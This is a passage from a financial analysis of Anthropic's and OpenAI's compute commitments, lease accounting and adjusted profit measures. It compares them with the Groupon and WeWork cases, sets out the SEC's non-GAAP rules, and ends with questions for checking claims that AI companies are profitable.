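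| 542 to 567 | 26 October | Purchases of 417, plus an estimate for later Google capacity |
| 630 | 27 October | Seven contracts for cloud services and leased equipment |
| About 800 | 28 October | Commitments to each partner, probably with the Google estimate |
| 895.4 | 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases |
| 900.9 | 10 November | The same, updated |

Parekh cites The Information for the $517 billion, and Almazora's $518 billion probably counts much the same deals, since the totals are so close. The total soon went out of date. Anthropic added about $245 billion in minimum obligations after June, according to Global Data Center Hub, which is more than enough to explain the $113 billion gap between the $517 billion and the $630 billion that Tully reported.

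Readers can reconstruct Tully's seven contracts from the amounts in the October filing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts cloud purchases at $475 billion, including $389.9 billion from four suppliers.

| Contract | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Google | 114.5 |
| Amazon | 110.0 |
| Microsoft | 44.9 |
| SpaceX (upper limit) | 120.5 |
| Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies | about 85 |
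| Broadcom equipment leases | 161 |
| Total | about 636 |

Anthropic also expects to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of further Google capacity between 2028 and 2031, but it leaves this estimate out of its table of obligations. Adding the estimate to the table's total gives $761 billion to $786 billion, close to the $800 billion that Parekh reports. Forlini's figure of $542 billion to $567 billion also includes the Google estimate. She dates the other $417 billion to 31 December 2025. That date is probably a mistake, because Global Data Center Hub puts Anthropic's purchase commitments on that day at only $54.6 billion.

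The $900.9 billion excludes the Google estimate but covers more contracts. It includes an estimated $451.2 billion of payments on leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not started by 30 September, as well as commitments it signed after that date. Some of these leases are for buildings and power, which Tully's seven contracts don't cover. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts the estimates that Anthropic leaves out at $150 billion to $175 billion, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

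### How much Anthropic cannot cancel

AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in contracts as non-cancellable, or about half. Tully's 70% is the same amount as a share of his smaller total. The three cloud minimums and the Broadcom leases add up to $437 billion, so they probably make up nearly all of the non-cancellable amount.

Anthropic can cancel part of another $218 billion. Most of the remaining $241 billion is probably leases of buildings and power. Some of these have exit terms or depend on conditions, such as the landlord obtaining finance or permits. Stopping research could therefore save a lot of money in the long run, particularly if Anthropic stopped before its suppliers finished building.

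EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and that $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments, the average for the following three and a quarter years is about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's sales were running at $80 billion a year in late October. If sales stopped growing, ending research would make the company profitable only if it also cancelled or resold capacity.

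Anthropic can pay for a while. It had $146.7 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, by Sean's figures, and then sold about $79 billion of shares in its stock-market listing. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans for a low-growth case that it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. Kahn adds that Anthropic has been offering business customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts that commit them to minimum payments. These contracts pass some of the risk to customers but still cover only a small part of its sales.

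### OpenAI's plans and contracts

The figures for OpenAI mix spending plans with signed contracts.

| Total, billions of dollars | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 600 | February | Target for compute by 2030 |
| 856 | July | Planned compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |
| 614 | November | Estimated spending by 2030 under known contracts |
| 730.4 | November | Full value of signed contracts, including upper limits |

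Stan (2026) reports both plans in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. She cautions that "infrastructure" in the July presentation may cover costs that the February target left out. Between May and July, OpenAI lowered its forecast of the cash it would use by 2030 from $305 billion to $278 billion, although July's planned spending was well above February's. Stan explains that partners are financing much of the construction.

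The $614 billion estimate comes from the investment firm Bernstein, as reported in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). It is lower than the full value of the contracts partly because some payments fall after 2030. Bernstein expects yearly spending to peak at $184 billion in 2031 if every contract runs on schedule. OpenAI's obligations arise as suppliers deliver capacity, so data centre delays would postpone them.

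OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon are worth about $300 billion, $250 billion and $138 billion. Their total, $688 billion, equals the amount for which AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms. OpenAI can cancel part of the other $42.4 billion. Until OpenAI publishes its terms, outsiders can't tell how much cash stopping research would save.

### From cloud services to leased equipment

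Anthropic is moving from cloud services to directly leased equipment, including $161 billion of five-year leases from the chip company Broadcom. The change can make its operating result look better without saving any cash.

Under American accounting rules, a lease is either an operating lease or a finance lease. An operating lease usually costs the same each year, much like a cloud service. A finance lease resembles buying the equipment with a loan. The company records an asset, spreads its cost over the lease as an operating cost, and records interest separately, below the operating result.

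Forlini gives $125.2 billion as the rent over five years, excluding interest. If these are the same leases, the other $35.8 billion is interest, which suggests that Anthropic treats at least some of them as finance leases. With equal payments at the end of each year, the interest rate would be about 9%. The next table compares such a lease with a cloud contract that costs the same, in billions of dollars.

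| Year | Cash paid under either contract | Operating cost, cloud service | Operating cost, finance lease | Interest on the lease | Total cost of the lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 25.0 | 11.3 | 36.3 |
| 2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 25.0 | 9.4 | 34.4 |
| 3 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 25.0 | 7.3 | 32.4 |
| 4 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 25.0 | 5.1 | 30.1 |
| 5 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 25.0 | 2.7 | 27.7 |

The finance lease improves the operating result by about $7 billion every year, but it makes the net result worse at first because interest is highest when the debt is largest. Cash from operations also looks better, because the company counts interest there but reports debt repayments under financing. In the first year, only $11.3 billion of the $32.2 billion reduces operating cash flow.

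A finance lease also raises the serving margin. If half of the chips serve customers who pay $80 billion a year, those chips cost $16.1 billion as a cloud service, which leaves a margin of 80%. Under a finance lease they cost $12.5 billion before interest, which leaves 84%. A reader who compares Anthropic's margins before and after the change could mistake the increase for an improvement in efficiency.

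Broadcom is also lending Anthropic money for the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest compounds and that Anthropic doesn't pay it in cash as it accrues. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Meanwhile, its cash flow would look healthy even as the cost of the chips grew.

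Leases that haven't started don't yet count as debt on the balance sheet. The European Central Bank estimated that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). The bank warned that such commitments can have much the same economic effect as debt.

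### How long a chip lasts

A company that owns chips must decide how many years to spread their cost over. For chips that cost $125.2 billion, that choice changes yearly profit by many billions of dollars.

| Assumed life | Yearly charge, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Three years | 41.7 |
| Four years | 31.3 |
| Five years | 25.0 |
| Six years | 20.9 |

Spreading the cost over six years instead of three would halve the yearly charge and raise yearly profit by almost $21 billion, with no effect on cash. A company that leases chips normally can't spread the cost over more years than the lease lasts unless it expects to own the chips afterwards. For the Broadcom leases, that limit is five years.

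Five years could still be too long, because newer chips process tokens more cheaply and an older one may be worth much less after three years even if it still works. While compute is scarce, a developer can keep using old chips profitably, since running them costs little more than the electricity. If compute became plentiful, old chips could lose most of their value. The developer might then have to record a large loss at once, and it would still owe the remaining rent.

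Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power and data centre agreements run for 20 years, with payments that rise each year and uncapped fuel costs. If Anthropic stopped research in 2028, most of its current chip leases would end within about five years, but it could still be paying for some of the power until the 2040s.

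## Adjusted profit measures and how to check them

Profit excluding training costs is an adjusted measure, meaning that it leaves out costs that accounting rules include. Fast-growing companies gave investors such figures long before AI developers did. Groupon and WeWork both made arguments similar to Altman's and Amodei's, and we now know how those companies fared.

### Groupon without its advertising

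Groupon emailed discount vouchers for restaurants and shops to its subscribers, and spent heavily on online advertising to sign up more subscribers. When it applied to list its shares in June 2011, its registration statement featured a profit measure that left out this advertising, share-based pay and the costs of buying other companies.

| Millions of dollars | 2010 | First quarter of 2011 |
|---|---|---|
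| Operating result | −420 | −117 |
| Online advertising to win subscribers | +242 | +180 |
| Share-based pay | +36 | +19 |
| Costs of acquiring companies | +203 | 0 |
| Adjusted result | 61 | 82 |

Groupon reasoned that the advertising was an investment in subscribers who would keep buying, and that it could cut the spending later. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, objected that advertising was a normal, recurring cash cost. In August 2011 Groupon began subtracting the advertising cost, which turned the 2010 profit of $61 million into a loss of $181 million.

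Groupon's chairman, Eric Lefkofsky, had also told Bloomberg that the company would be "wildly profitable". In a later version of its registration statement, Groupon told investors not to rely on the remark. OpenAI issued no such correction to Altman's "very profitable" remark because it wasn't selling shares to the public.

Groupon's reasoning was partly right. In 2012 it cut marketing by more than half, its revenue still rose, and it made an operating profit of about $99 million. But much of the new revenue came from selling goods directly, a different business from vouchers. Groupon had sold its shares at $20 in November 2011, and a year later they traded below $3.

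As with this advertising, companies pay cash for AI research every year and hope it brings sales later. The case for excluding research costs is weaker in one respect, since Groupon's subscribers could go on buying vouchers after the advertising stopped, while a model that nobody improves falls behind its rivals. Groupon's adjustment also produced a profit, whereas OpenAI would have lost money in 2025 even with those costs excluded. Groupon eventually tested its claim by cutting its advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic have kept increasing their research spending.

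### WeWork without its head office

WeWork took long leases on office buildings, fitted them out and rented desks to members, often by the month. In 2017 it had revenue of nearly $900 million and a net loss of $933 million. In April 2018 it told bond investors that its "community adjusted" earnings for 2017 were $233 million. Like many companies' adjusted measures, this one excluded interest, tax and depreciation. It also excluded marketing, administration and the cost of designing and developing new locations, so it showed roughly what the open buildings earned after their own rent and running costs.

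WeWork argued, much as Amodei does about models, that each building makes money and the company loses money because it keeps opening more. But WeWork's measure also excluded head-office costs that would have continued if it had stopped expanding. Altman's measure is stricter because it excludes only training costs.

The bond investors lent WeWork $702 million. SEC staff questioned the measure when WeWork prepared to list in 2019, and the company published a similar figure under the name "contribution margin". WeWork withdrew the offering in September after stock market investors objected to its losses, its valuation and its founder's control.

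WeWork went bankrupt in 2023, largely because of its leases. Its adjusted profit measure had counted rent as a cost, so the costs it excluded were at most part of the problem. The rent was fixed for years, while members could leave within months. Anthropic has a similar mismatch between its compute contracts and its usage-based sales, and readers can't tell how serious it is from an adjusted profit for a past year.

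### What the American rules require

Since 2003, the SEC's Regulation G has covered adjusted measures, which the SEC calls "non-GAAP" because they depart from generally accepted accounting principles. When a company that files reports with the SEC makes such a measure public, it must also provide the closest GAAP measure and a reconciliation, a table showing how the two differ. The rule also applies to speech, but an executive who gives an adjusted figure in an interview can comply by directing listeners to a reconciliation on the company's website.

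Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K adds stricter conditions for documents filed with the SEC. The company must give the official measure at least equal prominence and explain why the adjusted one is useful. It also can't exclude a cost by calling it "non-recurring" if it had a similar cost in the past two years or is reasonably likely to have one in the next two years.

SEC staff said in 2016 guidance that a measure could mislead if it left out normal, recurring cash costs of running the business. In December 2022, they added that a cost can count as recurring even if it comes at irregular intervals, and that whether it is normal depends on how it relates to the company's operations, revenue and strategy. The guidance is the staff's opinion and lacks the force of a rule, but a company that wants to list its shares has good reason to follow it.

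Profit excluding training would probably fail this test, because developers pay for training in cash, do so continually, and need it to produce what they sell. SiliconANGLE's *The $100B question* (2026) goes too far in calling training a cost of goods sold, since training next year's model doesn't help deliver this year's sales. The article also calls training the biggest cost, yet it puts the cost of training GPT-4 at about $150 million and the cost of serving it for two years at $2.3 billion. Both statements can be true only if "training" means all research in the first and a single model's training in the second.

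A developer has one legitimate way to publish a profit figure that excludes research costs. American companies must report the profit measure that their top management uses to run each business segment, and the SEC doesn't treat that figure as an adjusted measure when it appears in the notes to the accounts. A developer that managed serving and research as separate segments could report a profit on serving alongside the cost of research.

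### Interviews and private briefings

Regulation G did not apply to OpenAI when Altman spoke, or to Anthropic for most of 2026, because neither company was filing public reports. Fraud laws still cover private companies that sell shares, but a figure can be true and still be poorly defined.

The press reported several such figures for Anthropic in 2026. Analytics Drift, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a projected operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter, which deducted training costs but not share-based pay. In August, Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Anthropic was telling prospective investors it had a positive "adjusted operating income" for the same quarter. A gross margin of more than 80% was reported a month later. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, explains that this margin left out both training costs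 and payments to partners such as Amazon. That definition supports the earlier reading of the 85% margin as a margin over serving compute alone.

Two of these profit figures include training costs, but the margin excludes them. A reader who sees only the headlines could easily combine them into a claim that Anthropic never made.

Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg report of an 11% adjusted margin for the third quarter, but the margin in the amended filing was 15%, a difference of about $0.7 billion in profit. Revenue was only about $0.2 billion higher than Bloomberg had reported, so either the cost estimate or the definition of adjusted profit must have changed.

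Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared its registration effective on 18 November 2026. Regulation G now applies to its executives' public disclosures, but some of the claims in this debate would still fall outside it. "Each model makes money" contains no number, so it is doubtful whether it counts as a financial measure, and Amodei's stylised examples do not describe Anthropic's own results.

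### Anthropic's adjusted operating income

The next table reconciles Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 with its adjusted operating income. The largest item, the non-cash charge for changes in value, comes from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. The "other items" line is the rest of the difference between the net and operating results.

| First half of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
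|---|---|
| Net result | −80.75 |
| Changes in the value of convertible notes and similar contracts | +72.40 |
| Other items outside operations | +7.66 |
| Operating result | −0.69 |
| Share-based pay and other costs left out of the adjusted measure | +2.31 |
| Adjusted operating income | 1.62 |

The adjusted figure still includes research compute as a cost. Adding back about $6 billion of it as well would have given roughly $7.6 billion, so the adjusted figure is a much more conservative measure than profit excluding training.

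Nolan reports that adjusted profit leaves out share-based pay and charitable charges, and that the adjusted margin was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. Multiplying each margin by that quarter's revenue gives the approximate adjusted profit.

| Billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating result | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 |
| Costs left out | about 1.1 | about 1.2 | about 3.1 |
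| Adjusted operating income | about −0.6 | about 2.2 | about 2.5 |

On a similar definition of profit, Anthropic therefore made about four times the $559 million projected for the second quarter.

The third quarter's $3.1 billion includes the $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The other $1.1 billion, presumably mostly share-based pay, is close to the amounts in the first two quarters. Revenue more than tripled over the same period, so these costs fell from about 23% of revenue to about 7%.

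Adjusted measures can reveal bad news as well as hide it. Without the donation charge, Anthropic's operating margin was stable from the second quarter to the third, but its adjusted margin fell by four percentage points because compute costs rose relative to sales. Share-based pay fell relative to sales by about the same amount, so the two changes cancelled out in the operating margin.

Leaving out share-based pay is common, and the staff guidance on cash costs doesn't forbid it. But share-based pay is still a cost to shareholders, who own less of the company each time it issues shares to employees. The gap between the operating and adjusted results could also widen soon. At many start-ups, some of the employees' shares vest only when the company lists, and the company then records several years of share-based pay in one quarter. If Anthropic's shares work this way, its fourth-quarter operating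 result could be very poor while its adjusted result is unaffected.

### Compute efficiency

Anthropic's "compute efficiency", its revenue per dollar of compute, fell from 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 in the third. The ratio includes both research and serving compute, so the fall could have more than one cause. Inverting it gives compute spending per dollar of revenue, which can be split into research and serving to separate the causes.

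1 / compute efficiency = serving compute per dollar of revenue + research compute per dollar of revenue

The next table shows two ways the ratio could have fallen to 1.72, assuming that research took two-thirds of compute in the second quarter.

| | Serving compute per dollar of revenue | Research compute per dollar of revenue | Margin over serving compute | Compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
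| Second quarter | $0.16 | $0.32 | 84% | 2.08 |
| Third quarter, if only research became costlier | $0.16 | $0.42 | 84% | 1.72 |
| Third quarter, if only serving became costlier | $0.26 | $0.32 | 74% | 1.72 |

In the middle row, Anthropic has chosen to spend more on future models and its present business is as profitable as before, while in the bottom row its present business has become less profitable. Readers can't tell these two cases apart from the ratio.

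The ratio would also rise if Anthropic stopped research. With no research compute, the second quarter's ratio would have been about 6, regardless of later sales. Leasing equipment can also raise the ratio. In the previous section's example, choosing a finance lease over a cloud contract with equal payments would raise it by 29%.

The SEC's definition of an adjusted measure excludes ratios calculated entirely from official figures. Anthropic's published ratios match its revenue and compute lines, so Regulation G probably doesn't require a reconciliation. In separate guidance from 2020, the SEC asks companies to define such operating metrics clearly, say why they are useful and disclose any change in method.

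### The case for reporting tokens

The token figures that Strauss and O'Reilly want, modelled on oil producers' reports, would help separate these effects. They also want to know how much Anthropic pays each cloud partner and how much it earns through each one. They argue that existing SEC rules could secure most of the information about partners, but that token figures would need a new industry standard. They expect other developers to follow Anthropic's example when they go public. They think disclosure matters more at Anthropic because its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and ordinary shareholders have little influence.

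A developer would probably object that the figures would help its competitors and give large customers an argument for lower prices. Publishing only annual averages would reduce these risks, and developers have sometimes published such figures already. Google announced in May 2025 that it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, and DeepSeek has published its token counts and estimated costs.

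A better objection is that tokens differ far more than barrels do. Suppose a developer sells 100 trillion tokens a year from a large model at $10 per million, and serving them costs $3 per million. The next year it repeats those sales and adds 400 trillion tokens from a small model at $1 per million, which cost $0.40 per million to serve. Its average revenue per million tokens falls from $10 to $2.80, which looks like a collapse in prices, but its profit on serving rises from $700 million to $940 million.

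Oil producers have a milder version of this problem, which they handle by reporting oil and gas separately or by converting gas into barrels by energy content. AI has no accepted equivalent of energy content. Developers could report separately for each class of model and for input, cached input and output, but more detail would strengthen the objection about competitors.

Cost per token also depends on the choices discussed earlier, such as who pays for idle chips, which a common definition of a token would not settle. Splitting the compute expense between paying users, free users and research would help more in judging the claims in this debate. Companies already need this split to calculate the margins they show investors, and publishing it would reveal less to rivals than publishing each model's prices and costs.

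Strauss and O'Reilly published an article on 3 November 2026 calling for disclosure before the listing. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed on 20 November. The most visible addition to the prospectus after the article was a slightly higher total for compute commitments, which does not help separate serving from research. The SEC can still ask for more disclosure when it reviews Anthropic's annual reports, the first of which, for 2026, is due by the end of March 2027.

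### Seven questions for the next claim

These questions work best in order, because the later ones depend on the answers to the earlier ones.

1. Which profit does the speaker mean? It could be the margin on serving, the operating result, the net result, cash flow or the lifetime profit of a model. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable because its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion. It also had an operating loss in those months.
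2. Which costs has the speaker removed? "Training" can mean the final training run, all research compute or the whole research expense. Check also whether staff, marketing and payments to partners are still included.
3. Where are the free users? If their compute is in marketing or research, the margin on serving covers only part of the service.
4. Which period does the figure cover? One good quarter is weak evidence for a company whose results change as fast as Anthropic's. For a claim about a model, the development costs should come from the period before it went on sale.
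5. What is the source? Audited accounts are the best evidence, followed by unaudited accounts in a filing. Leaked figures, investor presentations and projections need more caution, and a remark in an interview needs the most.
6. Does the figure lead back to the operating result? Start from the operating result and add the removed costs one at a time. If the total doesn't match the claim, the speaker has removed something else or has removed the same cost twice.
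7. What would happen if the company stopped paying the cost? Allow for maintenance research and for contracts that would still require payment.

### The questions applied to an argument from 2026

In the spring of 2026, many people argued that AI companies were already making a profit on serving their models. OpenAI had spent $25 billion in the first half of 2025 on revenue of $4 billion, but they said most of that spending was on infrastructure for future training and future customers. Independent hosts were selling DeepSeek's V4-Pro for a fraction of what leading developers charged for slightly better models, so they reasoned that those developers must have been earning a good margin on each request. They concluded that if all funding stopped, AI would still be a profitable business and existing models would remain available.

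The profit in this argument is the margin on one additional metered request, but the conclusion is about whole businesses. That margin leaves out spending on research, staff, marketing, administration and payments to partners. It also leaves out the cost of serving free users, because the comparison is with hosts that charge for every token. Including free users halved OpenAI's serving margin for 2025.

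The prices are also from 2026, while the losses are from 2025, when OpenAI's margins were probably lower. The evidence about margins comes from other companies' prices, which are weak evidence about a closed model of unknown size. The $25 billion figure for the first half of 2025 is also doubtful, because OpenAI's audited operating costs for the whole year were $34 billion. That would leave only $9 billion for the second half, when the company was larger.

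Working back to the operating result shows that OpenAI lost money in 2025 even before deducting research spending, while Anthropic made a profit before deducting research compute in the first half of 2026. The argument was therefore correct for Anthropic, though the accounts that support it came out months later.

On the last question, the argument is stronger than the executives' was. A single developer might have to keep training to hold its customers, but the argument is only that the whole industry could stop at once. Even then, price competition and compute contracts could bankrupt some developers, but a new owner could take over the models, rent chips at the lower prices that would follow and continue the service. It is therefore much safer to predict that today's models would remain available than that the companies that made them would be profitable.
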